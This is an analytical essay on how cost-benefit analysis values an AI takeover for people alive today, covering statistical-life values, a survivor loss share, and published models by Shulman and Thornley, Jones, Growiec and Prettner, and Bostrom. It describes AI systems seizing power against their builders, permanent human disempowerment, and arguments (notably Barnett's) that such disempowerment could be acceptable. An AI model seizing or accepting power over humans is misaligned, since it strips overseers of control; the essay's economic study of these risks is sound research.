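# What losing control to AI would cost people alive today if no one were killed

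## How cost-benefit analysis values catastrophe for people alive today

Cost-benefit analysis adds up, in money, a policy's benefits and costs to the people it affects. Governments use it to decide on crash barriers, clean-air rules and vaccines. Economists and philosophers have also applied it to larger dangers, including the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a global catastrophe. Some of this work counts only effects on people alive today, an approach called present-generation accounting or a person-affecting stance. It leaves out everyone who might be born later, except to the extent that living people care enough about them to pay on their behalf. The calculation then mostly adds up deaths, because governments already put a price on death.

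Such a sum can miss a great deal. AI systems might seize power and kill everyone, or they might seize power and kill no one. In the second future, people stay in their homes, hospitals run and shops have food, but elections, courts and parliaments no longer decide anything, and no one will ever be able to restore them. An analyst who counts only deaths, at $10 million each, values the loss in the first future at $10 million for every person on Earth and the loss in the second at zero. Preventing the second would then be worth nothing, even if it were otherwise certain to happen. The analyst can reach that zero without believing self-government is worthless, just by leaving it out of the calculation.

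In a comparable case from ordinary regulation, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its new rules for fine particles and ozone would prevent, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency said its earlier valuations were too uncertain. Preventing those harms now adds nothing to the total benefits in the EPA's calculation, whatever the agency writes about them elsewhere.

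### Willingness to pay and the value of a statistical life

Cost-benefit analysis is based on willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to avoid a loss. (Willingness to accept, the least a person would take as payment for bearing the loss, can be much higher.) Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from a hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Removing the hazard would prevent one death on average, though nobody can say whose. The group would pay a total of $10 million (10,000 × $1,000), which is the value of a statistical life (VSL).

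The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* works through the same example for one person, dividing the $1,000 by the risk. The name "value of a statistical life" causes confusion, and the EPA proposed replacing it in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. The figure is a rate of exchange between money and small amounts of risk, not an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

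Safety has no direct market price, so economists use wages to infer how much money people accept for taking risks. Wage studies compare pay in more and less dangerous jobs, control for other differences between the jobs, and estimate the extra pay that goes with extra risk. If an additional 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death brings $1,000 more in wages, the implied value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. The method assumes that workers know the risks they run, and it leaves room for judgement about which studies to use. The US Department of Transportation began with 15 wage studies based on a complete US count of fatal workplace injuries and dropped six, two of them because their values, about $22 million and $36 million, looked implausibly high. The other nine ranged from roughly $7 million to $13 million, and the department adopted their average, $9.1 million in 2012 dollars,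 as its official figure.

Surveys ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk. They can describe any risk, including one that no job or product carries, which makes them attractive for unfamiliar risks such as an AI takeover. But the answers are hypothetical, and the amounts people state do not reliably rise in proportion to the risk. The EPA's default figure, $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, is based on 21 wage studies and five surveys.

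Ten million dollars is a round number for the value of a statistical life in US practice. The current official figure, from the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, because prices and incomes have grown. The value is mostly lower in other countries, because people with less money can pay less to reduce their risk of death. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) scales a US figure by each country's income per head and gets a world average of 3.76 million international dollars (a unit that adjusts for local prices) for 2024. A takeover would affect rich and poor countries together, so an analyst has to choose between using one value for everybody and counting the same loss for less in poorer countries.

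A more serious difficulty is that the evidence behind the VSL comes from small risks, and the chance of a takeover may not be small. For the risks that regulation ordinarily covers, the amount people will pay rises roughly in proportion to the risk, so someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would pay about $5,000 to remove a 5-in-10,000 risk. At the same rate, that person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1-in-100 risk and $10 million to escape certain death, but hardly anyone has $10 million. The Department of Transportation accepts that a constant VSL stops being appropriate once the payment takes up a substantial part of a year's income. EPA rules typically change a person's annual risk by at most 1 in 1,000, but *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, a study of COVID-19 policy, covers changes approaching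 1 in 100 in a single year. Its model therefore places a lower value on each further reduction in risk as the total reduction grows.

It is less clear at what level of risk people's willingness to pay stops rising in proportion to the risk. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) includes an expert's answers about what he would pay to avoid chances of death between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. His answers stayed within a factor of two of proportional, at a median of $20 million per statistical life, which implies a payment of about $1 million to avoid a 1 in 20 chance of death. These are one man's answers to hypothetical questions, and the model in the same work departs sharply from proportionality when risks are large.

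The problem is less serious for AI policy than it first appears, because a safety measure usually removes only a small part of the risk. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is normally used to value small changes in risk, so applying it to a measure that lowers the chance of takeover by one in 1,000 is roughly in line with normal practice. Multiplying the VSL by the whole chance of takeover, when that chance is one in ten, is a much larger departure from that practice.

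### Pricing harm short of death

Willingness to pay can measure harms other than death. In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life by the earnings the person would have lost, but they moved away from this method because earnings leave out most of what people value in being alive. Agencies also assign monetary values to injuries, and their method applies fairly directly to the survivors of an AI takeover.

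A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life weighted by its quality. A year in full health scores 1, a year as bad as being dead scores 0, and a year worse than death scores below 0. The US Department of Transportation uses QALY research to express each class of injury as a fraction of the value of a statistical life (VSL): 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.047 for a moderate one, 0.105 for a serious one, 0.266 for a severe one and 0.593 for a critical one. At a VSL of $9.6 million, preventing a serious injury is worth $1.01 million. The US truck and bus regulator uses the same fractions to estimate the cost of crashes in its *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025).

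A survivor's loss under AI rule can go on the same scale. Let λ, the survivor's loss share, be that loss as a fraction of the value of a life. If a person's remaining years would have scored 1 and now score 0.8, λ is 0.2. It is above 1 if life under AI rule is worse than death, and negative if life improves. The hard part is finding how much losing control lowers the score. A scale that measures health alone gives a perfectly healthy person with no say in anything a score of 1, so λ is zero and the analysis still leaves out the loss of control. Pega and colleagues add that converting a VSL into a value per life year takes restrictive assumptions that may not hold in practice.

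Equivalent variation instead measures the loss as the cut in income or consumption that would leave a person as badly off as the event would. Someone who would find permanent AI rule exactly as bad as losing half her consumption for life has an equivalent variation of one half. That does not make λ one half, because the consumption she would give up first matters less to her than the consumption that keeps her alive.

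A worked conversion shows how much this matters. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, weigh faster economic growth against AI risk with a standard family of utility functions, formulas that turn consumption into well-being. Death scores zero, and consumption *c* counts in multiples of the minimum that a person needs to survive. In the simplest member of the family, well-being is the natural logarithm of *c*. If a takeover is as bad as losing a fraction *x* of consumption, then

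λ = −ln(1 − *x*) / ln *c*

For a person who consumes 20 times the minimum, losing half of that consumption gives λ ≈ 0.23. Under the most risk-averse function the two economists try, in which extra consumption adds little once a person is comfortable, the same loss gives about 0.05. Two analysts could therefore agree on what loss of income the takeover is equivalent to and still differ fourfold on λ.

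### What a takeover would take away

AI takeover here means that AI systems seize effectively all power against the intentions of the people who built them. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, also uses the term only for AI systems that actively seize power, and excludes cases where a group of humans uses AI to take over or where the world becomes too complicated for people to steer. Growiec and Prettner define takeover more broadly, as AI making the most important decisions when humans can no longer interfere, even if people handed over those decisions willingly and the AI serves them well. Their best outcome, "cornucopia", counts as a takeover under this definition. So a probability estimated for the broader definition should not be used in a cost-benefit calculation about the narrower one.

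Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose the ability to shape the decisions that govern their lives, with no realistic way to regain it. Like extinction, it is an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a disempowered population could be large, healthy and prosperous, so a death toll cannot measure the severity of the outcome. They also insist that permanence must be argued for separately, since people delegate decisions all the time and can usually take them back. For a person alive today, a loss of control that lasts 80 years is about as long as one that lasts forever, so in an analysis limited to the present generation, the difference matters only through what people want for those who come after them.

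A survivor might lose personal autonomy, material welfare or political power. Bales similarly distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Domination is being subject to illegitimate power over what one does. A good basketball coach does not dominate the players, because they consent to the coach's power and it is used for their benefit. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a decent life, including food, shelter, friendships and meaningful work, so it covers material welfare and much of autonomy. Disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a whole, when humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

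People could suffer some of these losses without the others. An AI system that wanted human labour might hire people and pay them well, and one that wanted to prevent a threat might only need to deny humans a few dangerous technologies, much as governments do now. Daily life could then continue almost unchanged while humanity had no influence over the direction of civilisation. Domination is even harder to observe, because on one account a power that could override people at will dominates them even if it never does so. Since λ is a single number, it has to combine all these gains and losses, and a gain in wealth may offset part of a loss in political power.

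Disenfranchisement is also hard to value per person. Under Bales's definition, humanity keeps its influence even when one human dictator makes all the decisions. Someone who already lives under a dictator has little political power to lose, and a voter in a large democracy has one vote among millions. The λ for disenfranchisement may therefore be small if people value only their personal share of influence, but it could be much larger if they also value living in a society that humans govern.

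### The expected loss and the break-even condition

The pieces fit together in a short formula. Let *p* be the probability of a takeover, *V* the VSL, and *d* the fatality share, meaning the expected fraction of living people who die if a takeover happens; estimates of *d* range widely. Given a takeover, an average person dies with probability *d* and loses *V*, or survives with probability 1 − *d* and loses λ*V*. Hence

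expected loss per person = *p* × *V* × [*d* + (1 − *d*)λ]

The bracket is the average severity of a takeover, on a scale where death counts as 1. When everyone dies, *d* is 1 and λ has no effect. The fewer people die, the more λ matters, and survivors' losses outweigh the deaths when λ exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*).

Published work tends to fix λ without discussing it. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and the economist Charles Jones weighs growth against extinction, so neither analysis counts a takeover without deaths. At the other extreme, Growiec and Prettner group extinction and permanent disempowerment together as "doom" and score misaligned AI as immediate extinction, which in effect sets λ at 1.

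Now suppose a safety measure costs *C* per person and lowers the probability of takeover from *p* to *p* − Δ, while leaving *d* and λ as they were. The expected loss falls by Δ × *V* × [*d* + (1 − *d*)λ]. The measure is worthwhile if that saving exceeds *C*, and so, as long as the bracket is positive, if

Δ > *C* / (*V*[*d* + (1 − *d*)λ])

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the smallest cut in risk that would justify the measure's cost. A measure cannot cut the risk by more than *p*, so if the break-even probability is higher than *p*, even eliminating the risk would not justify the cost. If λ is negative enough to make the bracket negative, then on this accounting the average person gains from a takeover and preventing it does harm.

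If the analysis counts only deaths, a takeover that kills no one has *d* = 0 and λ = 0. The bracket is then zero, so the saving is zero for every Δ, and no cut in risk justifies any spending, even a cut from certainty to zero. If λ is positive, the threshold for the same takeover is finite, at *C*/(λ*V*).

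## The view that deaths are what should be counted

An analyst can have good reasons to count only deaths and leave out survivors' losses. Governments already price small changes in the risk of dying, but a price for lost self-government would have to be worked out almost from scratch. Nearly everyone agrees that billions of deaths would be terrible, while people disagree much more about what freedom is worth and whether it matters that future generations come to exist. If the deaths a safety measure could prevent are enough to justify its cost, nobody has to settle those disagreements before acting. Including survivors' losses would only strengthen the case, as long as survivors do lose something.

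Shulman and Thornley add a political reason. Longtermists, people especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, often defend spending on catastrophe prevention by pointing to the vast number of people who would never live if humanity died out. They think a democratic government could not act on this argument, because if the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction would justify extreme sacrifices now. Their examples include higher taxes on consumption, cuts to Social Security and medical care, and remote colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation and never rejoin the outside world. A government that tried this would lose most of its support. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens would pay, so policies based on it rarely require much more from them than is in their own interest. US agencies have had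 to carry out such analysis for major regulations since the Reagan administration.

The political reason doesn't apply only to deaths, though. A policy based on what citizens would pay should count anything they would pay to avoid, and some would presumably pay to avoid living under the permanent rule of machines. The practical reason is a better one for counting deaths alone, because it treats the result as a lower bound on the true loss. Whether the published sums are lower bounds depends on how they were calculated.

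### A $400 billion package of precautions

Shulman and Thornley consider nuclear war, pandemics and AI as possible causes of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose that the US government spend up to $400 billion over ten years on precautions. Nearly all the money would go to pandemic precautions, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network that monitors wastewater for dangerous pathogens. Nuclear measures would get up to $10 billion, as would AI safety research and governance.

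They assume that the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so an event that kills 5 billion would kill at least five in every nine people. If Americans run the same risk as everyone else, each American's chance of dying falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

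The government pays before it gets the benefit, so the calculation also needs a discount rate. Shulman and Thornley suppose that the whole cost falls at the start of the decade and the whole reduction in risk comes at the end. They discount at 7% a year, the higher of the two rates that the White House's regulatory office told agencies to use:

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

That is well over $400 billion. Some of the benefit goes to children not yet born, but about 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. The package therefore passes even if only people alive today count.

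Most of these choices are deliberately unfavorable to the package. The two authors think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. The benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost, with that figure, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate. The authors also leave out lives saved in other countries and smaller catastrophes that the same precautions would prevent.

The weakest step is the estimate of 0.1 percentage points, which no data support. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds like this one that differ in the facts people are uncertain about. They think it plausible that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is a guess, though a modest one, and a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the AI part of the budget. At the same value per unit of risk reduction, $10 billion is worth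 spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000.

### How much of national income to spend

Asking how much to spend on AI risk in total gives much larger sums. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts by valuing a statistical life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. The payment can exceed a year's income because it protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. If the danger arises once in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the payment over that period at 5% to 10% of income a year. The right amount is lower to the extent that the spending fails to reduce the risk.

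Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, so a similar effort against a larger risk would not be outlandish. He acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the ideal amount. The comparison also holds only if a 1% chance of AI catastrophe means a 1% chance of dying, since the 0.3% was a death rate.

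In his model, a representative person divides income between consumption and efforts to reduce the risk. At the end of a period, ten years in the main case, humanity either dies out or carries on. If *s* is the best share of income to spend on reducing the risk, then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

δ is the chance of extinction, and η is the percentage by which that chance falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of a person's remaining life, *v*, is measured in years of consumption. Average US consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it. With δ at 1% and η at only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, and the person should spend a little under 2% of income.

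That is a cautious first estimate. In the full model, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction, half of which is avoidable, and supposes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which still leaves a risk of 0.67%. The best level of spending ranges from 5.9% of GDP, if only a fifth of the risk is avoidable, to 23.2%, if the risk is twice as large, when he changes one assumption at a time and gives no weight to future generations. Giving weight to one future generation as numerous as the present one raises the main estimate to 29.5%.

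He also runs the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an extinction risk between zero and 2%. The right amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

The best amount to spend is zero when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. By Jones's rule of thumb, and with his main assumptions about effectiveness, spending stops being worthwhile once the risk of extinction falls below about a third of 1%. The best amount therefore depends heavily on the share of people a takeover would kill. Someone who thought a takeover had a 1% chance of happening and would kill one person in five would put their own risk of death at 0.2%. If they counted only deaths, the best amount to spend in this model would be zero. The model leaves out what the surviving four in five would lose, because its only outcomes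 are extinction and a normal life.

### Whether people would pay for it

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest much more in reducing the danger, but doubts whether an ordinary VSL measures what people would pay to prevent extinction. The VSL comes from risks that kill some people and leave everyone else alive, so Jones has to assume that losing everybody costs exactly the sum of losing each person. Ordinary safety spending also mainly protects whoever pays for it, as when people lowered their own risk by staying at home during the pandemic, whereas a country that pays to prevent a worldwide AI disaster protects every other country for free.

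Chevalier tests these doubts on asteroids, which can also destroy a city or a civilisation. She estimates the chance of an asteroid collision fatal to all or a substantial part of the United States at about 2.4 in a million per year, and guesses that the US planetary defence programme has halved it. Over ten years, that lowers each American's risk by 1.2 in 100,000, which saves about 4,000 lives in expectation. The programme has cost at most about $3 billion, so the government has behaved as if an American life were worth around $0.75 million. The comparable figure in Jones's calculation is $7.5 million rather than $10 million, because people would be ten years older when the danger arrived.

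These are rough estimates, and Chevalier lists several adjustments that would raise the implied value. Even so, governments seem to spend far less on this risk than the VSL would justify. Public opposition does not seem to be the reason, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey she cites thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Countries may also be waiting for others to pay. Europe spends about half as much per head as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

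The asteroid case weakens the claim that governments have already put a price on the relevant loss. They have priced ordinary deaths, which happen a few at a time, but their one comparable programme to prevent everyone's death implies a price per death about a tenth as high. The case is weaker evidence against the claim that voters would accept more spending, since voters appear willing to accept it here.

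### Paying with most of one's consumption

Growiec and Prettner get even larger numbers using equivalent variation. They compare a guaranteed life in cornucopia, where AI serves people well and consumption grows by as much as 30% a year, with one in which AI might turn out badly. A person in their model would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance that everyone dies at the moment of takeover. The figure rises to 93.9% if survivors would also face a 10% chance of human extinction 50 years later. Even when both chances are only 1%, the person would give up at least 10%.

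These results use the logarithmic measure of well-being from the previous section, and a short formula reproduces the first of them. Let *p* be the chance of immediate extinction, *c* today's consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, *g* the growth rate and ρ the rate at which people discount the future. Then

share of consumption given up = 1 − exp[−*p*(ln *c* + *g*/ρ)]

With growth at 30% and a discount rate of 3%, *g*/ρ is 10, so about half of the result comes from the prospect of great wealth. This growth also makes the sacrifice less severe than it sounds, because someone who gives up 87.5% of her consumption is back at today's level in about seven years and far above it soon afterwards.

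The published figures fit the formula only if *c* is about 47,000, which looks like a yearly amount in dollars, not a multiple of subsistence. With *c* at 20, the same person would give up about 73% to avoid death, which is still an enormous payment.

Growiec and Prettner describe people who survive a takeover and are worse off. One of their scenarios covers the side effects of rapid growth under AI control, including loss of agency and purpose, weaker social ties and suffering in a dystopian world. They say this could end in permanent incapacitation without extinction, but their equations treat all of it as a rising chance that humanity dies out. In another scenario, the AI stops working and people may fall back to primitive technology amid violent conflict, but they attach no numbers to that life. Where they put a date on extinction, people enjoy the full growth rate of cornucopia until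 that date, so the survivors in the calculation are richer than anyone today until they die.

### Chances of catastrophe and chances of death

All these calculations need a probability of death, but the best-known estimates of AI risk measure something else. Shulman and Thornley take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these imply a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century, or 1.85% in a decade. Since at least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, they conclude that an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

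Ord's 10%, however, is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes a takeover that killed nobody but ended human control forever. Such a takeover would not count as a global catastrophe that kills 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley adjust for this difference in the case of nuclear war. They replace Ord's estimate of the existential risk, 1 in 1,000, with the chance of a full-scale war, because a war could kill billions of people and still allow humanity to recover. They note that the pandemic figure should go up for the same reason. For AI they keep the 10%, although an AI catastrophe could be permanent and leave most people alive. An AI disaster might also kill billions without being permanent, so 10% could be too high or too low for the chance of a global catastrophe.

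If none of the AI catastrophes in Ord's 10% killed anyone, the 1% chance of death would fall to about 0.45%. The $646 billion figure would not change, because it depends on the assumed cut of 0.1 percentage points and not on the total risk. But the nuclear and biological precautions would have to produce the whole cut, from less than half of the original risk. They might still be worthwhile, since Shulman and Thornley argue separately that the pandemic measures pay for themselves against outbreaks the size of Covid-19. The spending on AI would no longer be justified, even if takeover remained as likely as before.

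Surveys of experts have the same problem. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median answer was a 5% chance of either human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, with no separate figure for each. Jones cites a later survey, with a median of 5% or 10% depending on the question, as evidence about existential risk, but then models extinction alone. His main assumption of 1% would match the survey's 5% if extinction made up one-fifth of it, setting aside differences in time horizon. Growiec and Prettner go further and report Ord's estimates as probabilities of human extinction, even though their own definition of existential risk includes futures in which humans survive in a drastically worse state.

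The same substitution can happen with prices. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort scenarios in which humans lose control of AI by the economic damage they would do. Of 40 such scenarios, they found 12 specific enough to price. One comes from Leonard Dung, who defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, and compares it with what humans have done to chimpanzees. Dung also thinks extinction is its most likely form, so Stix and colleagues file the scenario under extinction and price it at $487 trillion to $600 trillion.

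The upper figure comes from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued each life at $50,000, one two-hundredth of the usual US figure of $10 million. At his value, a total of $600 trillion requires 12 billion lives, more than there are people alive. At the usual US figure, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, about 150 times the middle of the range. The lower figure is the world's total wealth, on the grounds that extinction would destroy all of it.

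Neither figure applies to people who are alive but powerless. Posner's puts a price on deaths, but no one would have died, and houses, farms and factories would still exist after humans lost control of them. If Dung is right that extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, the price may be reasonable for that part of the risk, but it doesn't give a separate value for the rest. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their work because it is so uncertain. They also suggest that later studies could measure severity by health or well-being instead of economic damage, which would be much closer to estimating λ.

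In the notation of the previous section, an analyst who treats every takeover as the death of everyone records an expected loss of *pV* per person. This overcounts deaths by *p*(1 − *d*)*V*, because a share 1 − *d* of people would survive, and omits those survivors' losses of *p*(1 − *d*)λ*V*. The two errors cancel if λ is 1, meaning that losing control forever is as bad as dying. If λ is lower, the total is too high, so it is not a floor, contrary to the practical argument. Replacing *p* with an accurate risk of death, *pd*, does produce a floor if λ is positive, but only because it omits the survivors' losses entirely.

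## The view that survivors of a takeover may lose little or even gain

People who survive a takeover may not end up worse off. AI systems able to seize power from every government could probably also cure diseases and run a very productive economy, and survivors might benefit from both.

### Forty years or 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and illness. Superintelligence might cure both, so people could also die because it was never built.

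In his simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, a person lives another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once. Let *x* be the probability of that. Launching raises average life expectancy if

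(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The highest tolerable risk depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, that risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. In the discussion under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

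He says the simple model is meant to show only that average life expectancy would rise under its assumptions, even with a 97% risk of extinction, and not that such a risk is acceptable. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, partly because nobody fully controls the timing of AI and a badly run pause could do harm. He also sets aside impersonal value, including the value of future generations, and says he would not endorse the present-generation stance as the whole of ethics.

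### What a tolerable risk of 100% assumes

The 97% is a limit on the probability of extinction. Bostrom adds that the tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence, whose goals conflict with what people want, could be "plausibly as high as 100%", because such an AI might not kill everyone. Taken literally, this means people alive today could be better off with an AI that was certain to be misaligned than with no superintelligence at all.

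According to a footnote, the risk *x* can stand for the expected share of the population that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. If misalignment is certain and kills half of humanity, *x* is 50%, which is far below the limit, so the formula still favors launching. The average across everyone comes to 700 years of good life because the formula gives each survivor of the misaligned AI 1,400 years, the same as if the AI had worked as intended.

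On that assumption, a takeover could kill 97 people in every 100 and still pass, because the three survivors would bring the average to 42 years. A commenter on the forum version describes this bargain and expects nearly everyone to find it horrible. Bostrom replies that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results are the same, and that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Haggstrom complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Both objections would apply even if the survivors did as well as the formula assumes.

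It is not obvious that survivors of a takeover would get the long lives. Another commenter doubts that everybody would get them even after a successful launch. If only 3,000 billionaires did, average life expectancy across 8 billion people would rise by about four and a half hours. An AI that had taken power against its builders' intentions might hand out the medicine, since doing so could use very few of its resources, but the model gives no reason to expect this. If the AI left people with the 40 years they would ordinarily have, a 100% risk of takeover would be tolerable only if nobody died and the survivors lost nothing.

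### Putting survivors into the model

To drop the assumption, let *p* be the probability that a launch leads to a takeover, and let *d* be the fatality share as before. Survivors live *L* more years at quality *q*, where 1 is the quality of life today and a negative number is worse than death. (Bostrom uses only positive weights.) After a takeover, the average person then gets

*W* = (1 − *d*) × *L* × *q*

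years of good life, counting the dead as zero. Launching beats never launching if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 + *p* × *W* > 40

As long as *W* is below 40, this rearranges to

*p* < 1,360 / (1,400 − *W*)

If *W* is 40 or more, any probability of takeover passes, because the average person would be at least as well off as now even if takeover were certain.

If half of humanity survives for 40 years at half the present quality of life, *W* is 0.5 × 40 × 0.5 = 10, and the limit on *p* is 1,360/1,390, or 97.8%, barely above the 97.1% that applies when everyone dies. If everyone survives for 1,400 years in a life as bad as normal life is good (*q* = −1), *W* is −1,400, and the limit falls to 1,360/2,800, or 48.6%.

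The limit moves so little in the half-survival case because a successful launch adds 1,360 years per person, 34 times what people have now, and no treatment of survivors who live ordinary lifespans can compete with that. The bracket from the expected-loss formula, *d* + (1 − *d*)λ, makes the comparison exact. Launching passes if

*p* / (1 − *p*) < 34 / [*d* + (1 − *d*)λ]

With half the population dead and λ at 0.5 for the rest, the bracket is 0.75, far below 34. If survivors instead live 1,400 bad years, λ is 36, because each loses 40 good years and gets 35 times as many bad ones. This loss is about as large as the gain from success because the same medicine extends life in both cases.

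Bostrom's fuller models discount future years, usually by 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 years of expected life count as about 33 and 40 years count as about 18, so the 34 in the formula shrinks to about 0.8 and what happens to survivors matters much more.

| What a takeover does to people | Highest tolerable *p*, no discounting | Highest tolerable *p*, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 97.1% | 44% |
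| Half survive, ordinary lifespan, quality 0.5 | 97.8% | 51% |
| Everyone survives, ordinary lifespan, quality 0.8 | 99.4% | 80% |
| Everyone survives, ordinary lifespan, quality −1 | 94.4% | 28% |
| Everyone survives, 1,400 years, quality −1 | 48.6% | 22% |

At a 3% discount rate, the tolerable risk of a takeover that lowers everyone's quality of life by a fifth is nearly twice the tolerable risk of one that kills everyone. An analysis that uses this rate but leaves out the survivors is unlikely to be even roughly right.

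An indifferent AI would not be enough to cause the worst case, in which people live 1,400 years that are worse than death. People could often choose to end such lives, so someone would have to keep them alive against their will. A commenter on the forum version thinks inescapable servitude is quite likely, but mainly because powerful people might align AI to themselves and use it to rule everyone else, which would be a human seizure of power rather than an AI takeover. Another participant answers that there would be no economic reason for servitude once machines are better than people at everything, though this does not rule out cruelty for its own sake.

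The milder cases depend on a quality score that may not capture what people want. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, points out in the same discussion that people may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that AI could help them understand it by explaining things better, and that people already don't understand how most of the technology they use works.

### How long to wait

Few people face a choice between launching today and never launching. Bostrom therefore also asks how long it would be worth waiting while researchers make AI safer. Each year of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe, but people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. Without discounting, and with survivors added, the best wait in years is

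(1/*r*) × ln[*k* × *p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. Yearly mortality is *m*₀ without superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful launch (1/1,400). The factor *k* = 1 − *W*/1,400 adjusts for survivors. Setting *k* to 1 gives Bostrom's formula, which assumes that everyone dies.

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is about eight months. If half the population would survive a takeover for 40 years at half quality, *k* is 0.993 and the wait shortens by less than a month. If everyone would live 1,400 years at quality −1, *k* is 2 and the wait grows to more than seven years. Bostrom loosely advises moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. The length of that pause could depend heavily on whether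 a failed launch would mean death or something worse.

### The argument from trade

The calculations so far take the survivors' quality of life as given. One argument for expecting it to be high is based on trade.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025) describes a loss of control in which AI systems need not seize power. As machines outcompete people in work, decision-making, art and companionship, institutions gradually switch to them and human influence fades. In the forum discussion of the paper, Matthew Barnett argues that a peaceful change like this could be good. He compares it with the decline of the aristocracy in the industrial revolution, when aristocrats lost relative power as a class but did not necessarily live worse as individuals, and most other people gained. In his view, humans and AI systems with different goals could likewise both benefit from trade.

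Barnett's premise that "the world is not zero sum" is more about well-being than about power. Some kinds of power come at someone else's expense. Bales observes that nobody can dominate without dominating someone, but everyone's ability to get things done can grow at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets richer, and the patients become more capable too. So people could lose nearly all their political power and still gain overall, which would make λ negative.

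In April 2024, commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett had described such a world, where humans receive less than 1% of world income but have a high absolute standard of living. He called this outcome OK and more or less the default, and thought a much worse kind of disempowerment less likely. The paper's author replied that he had mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction, so the two were partly discussing different events, with very different values of λ.

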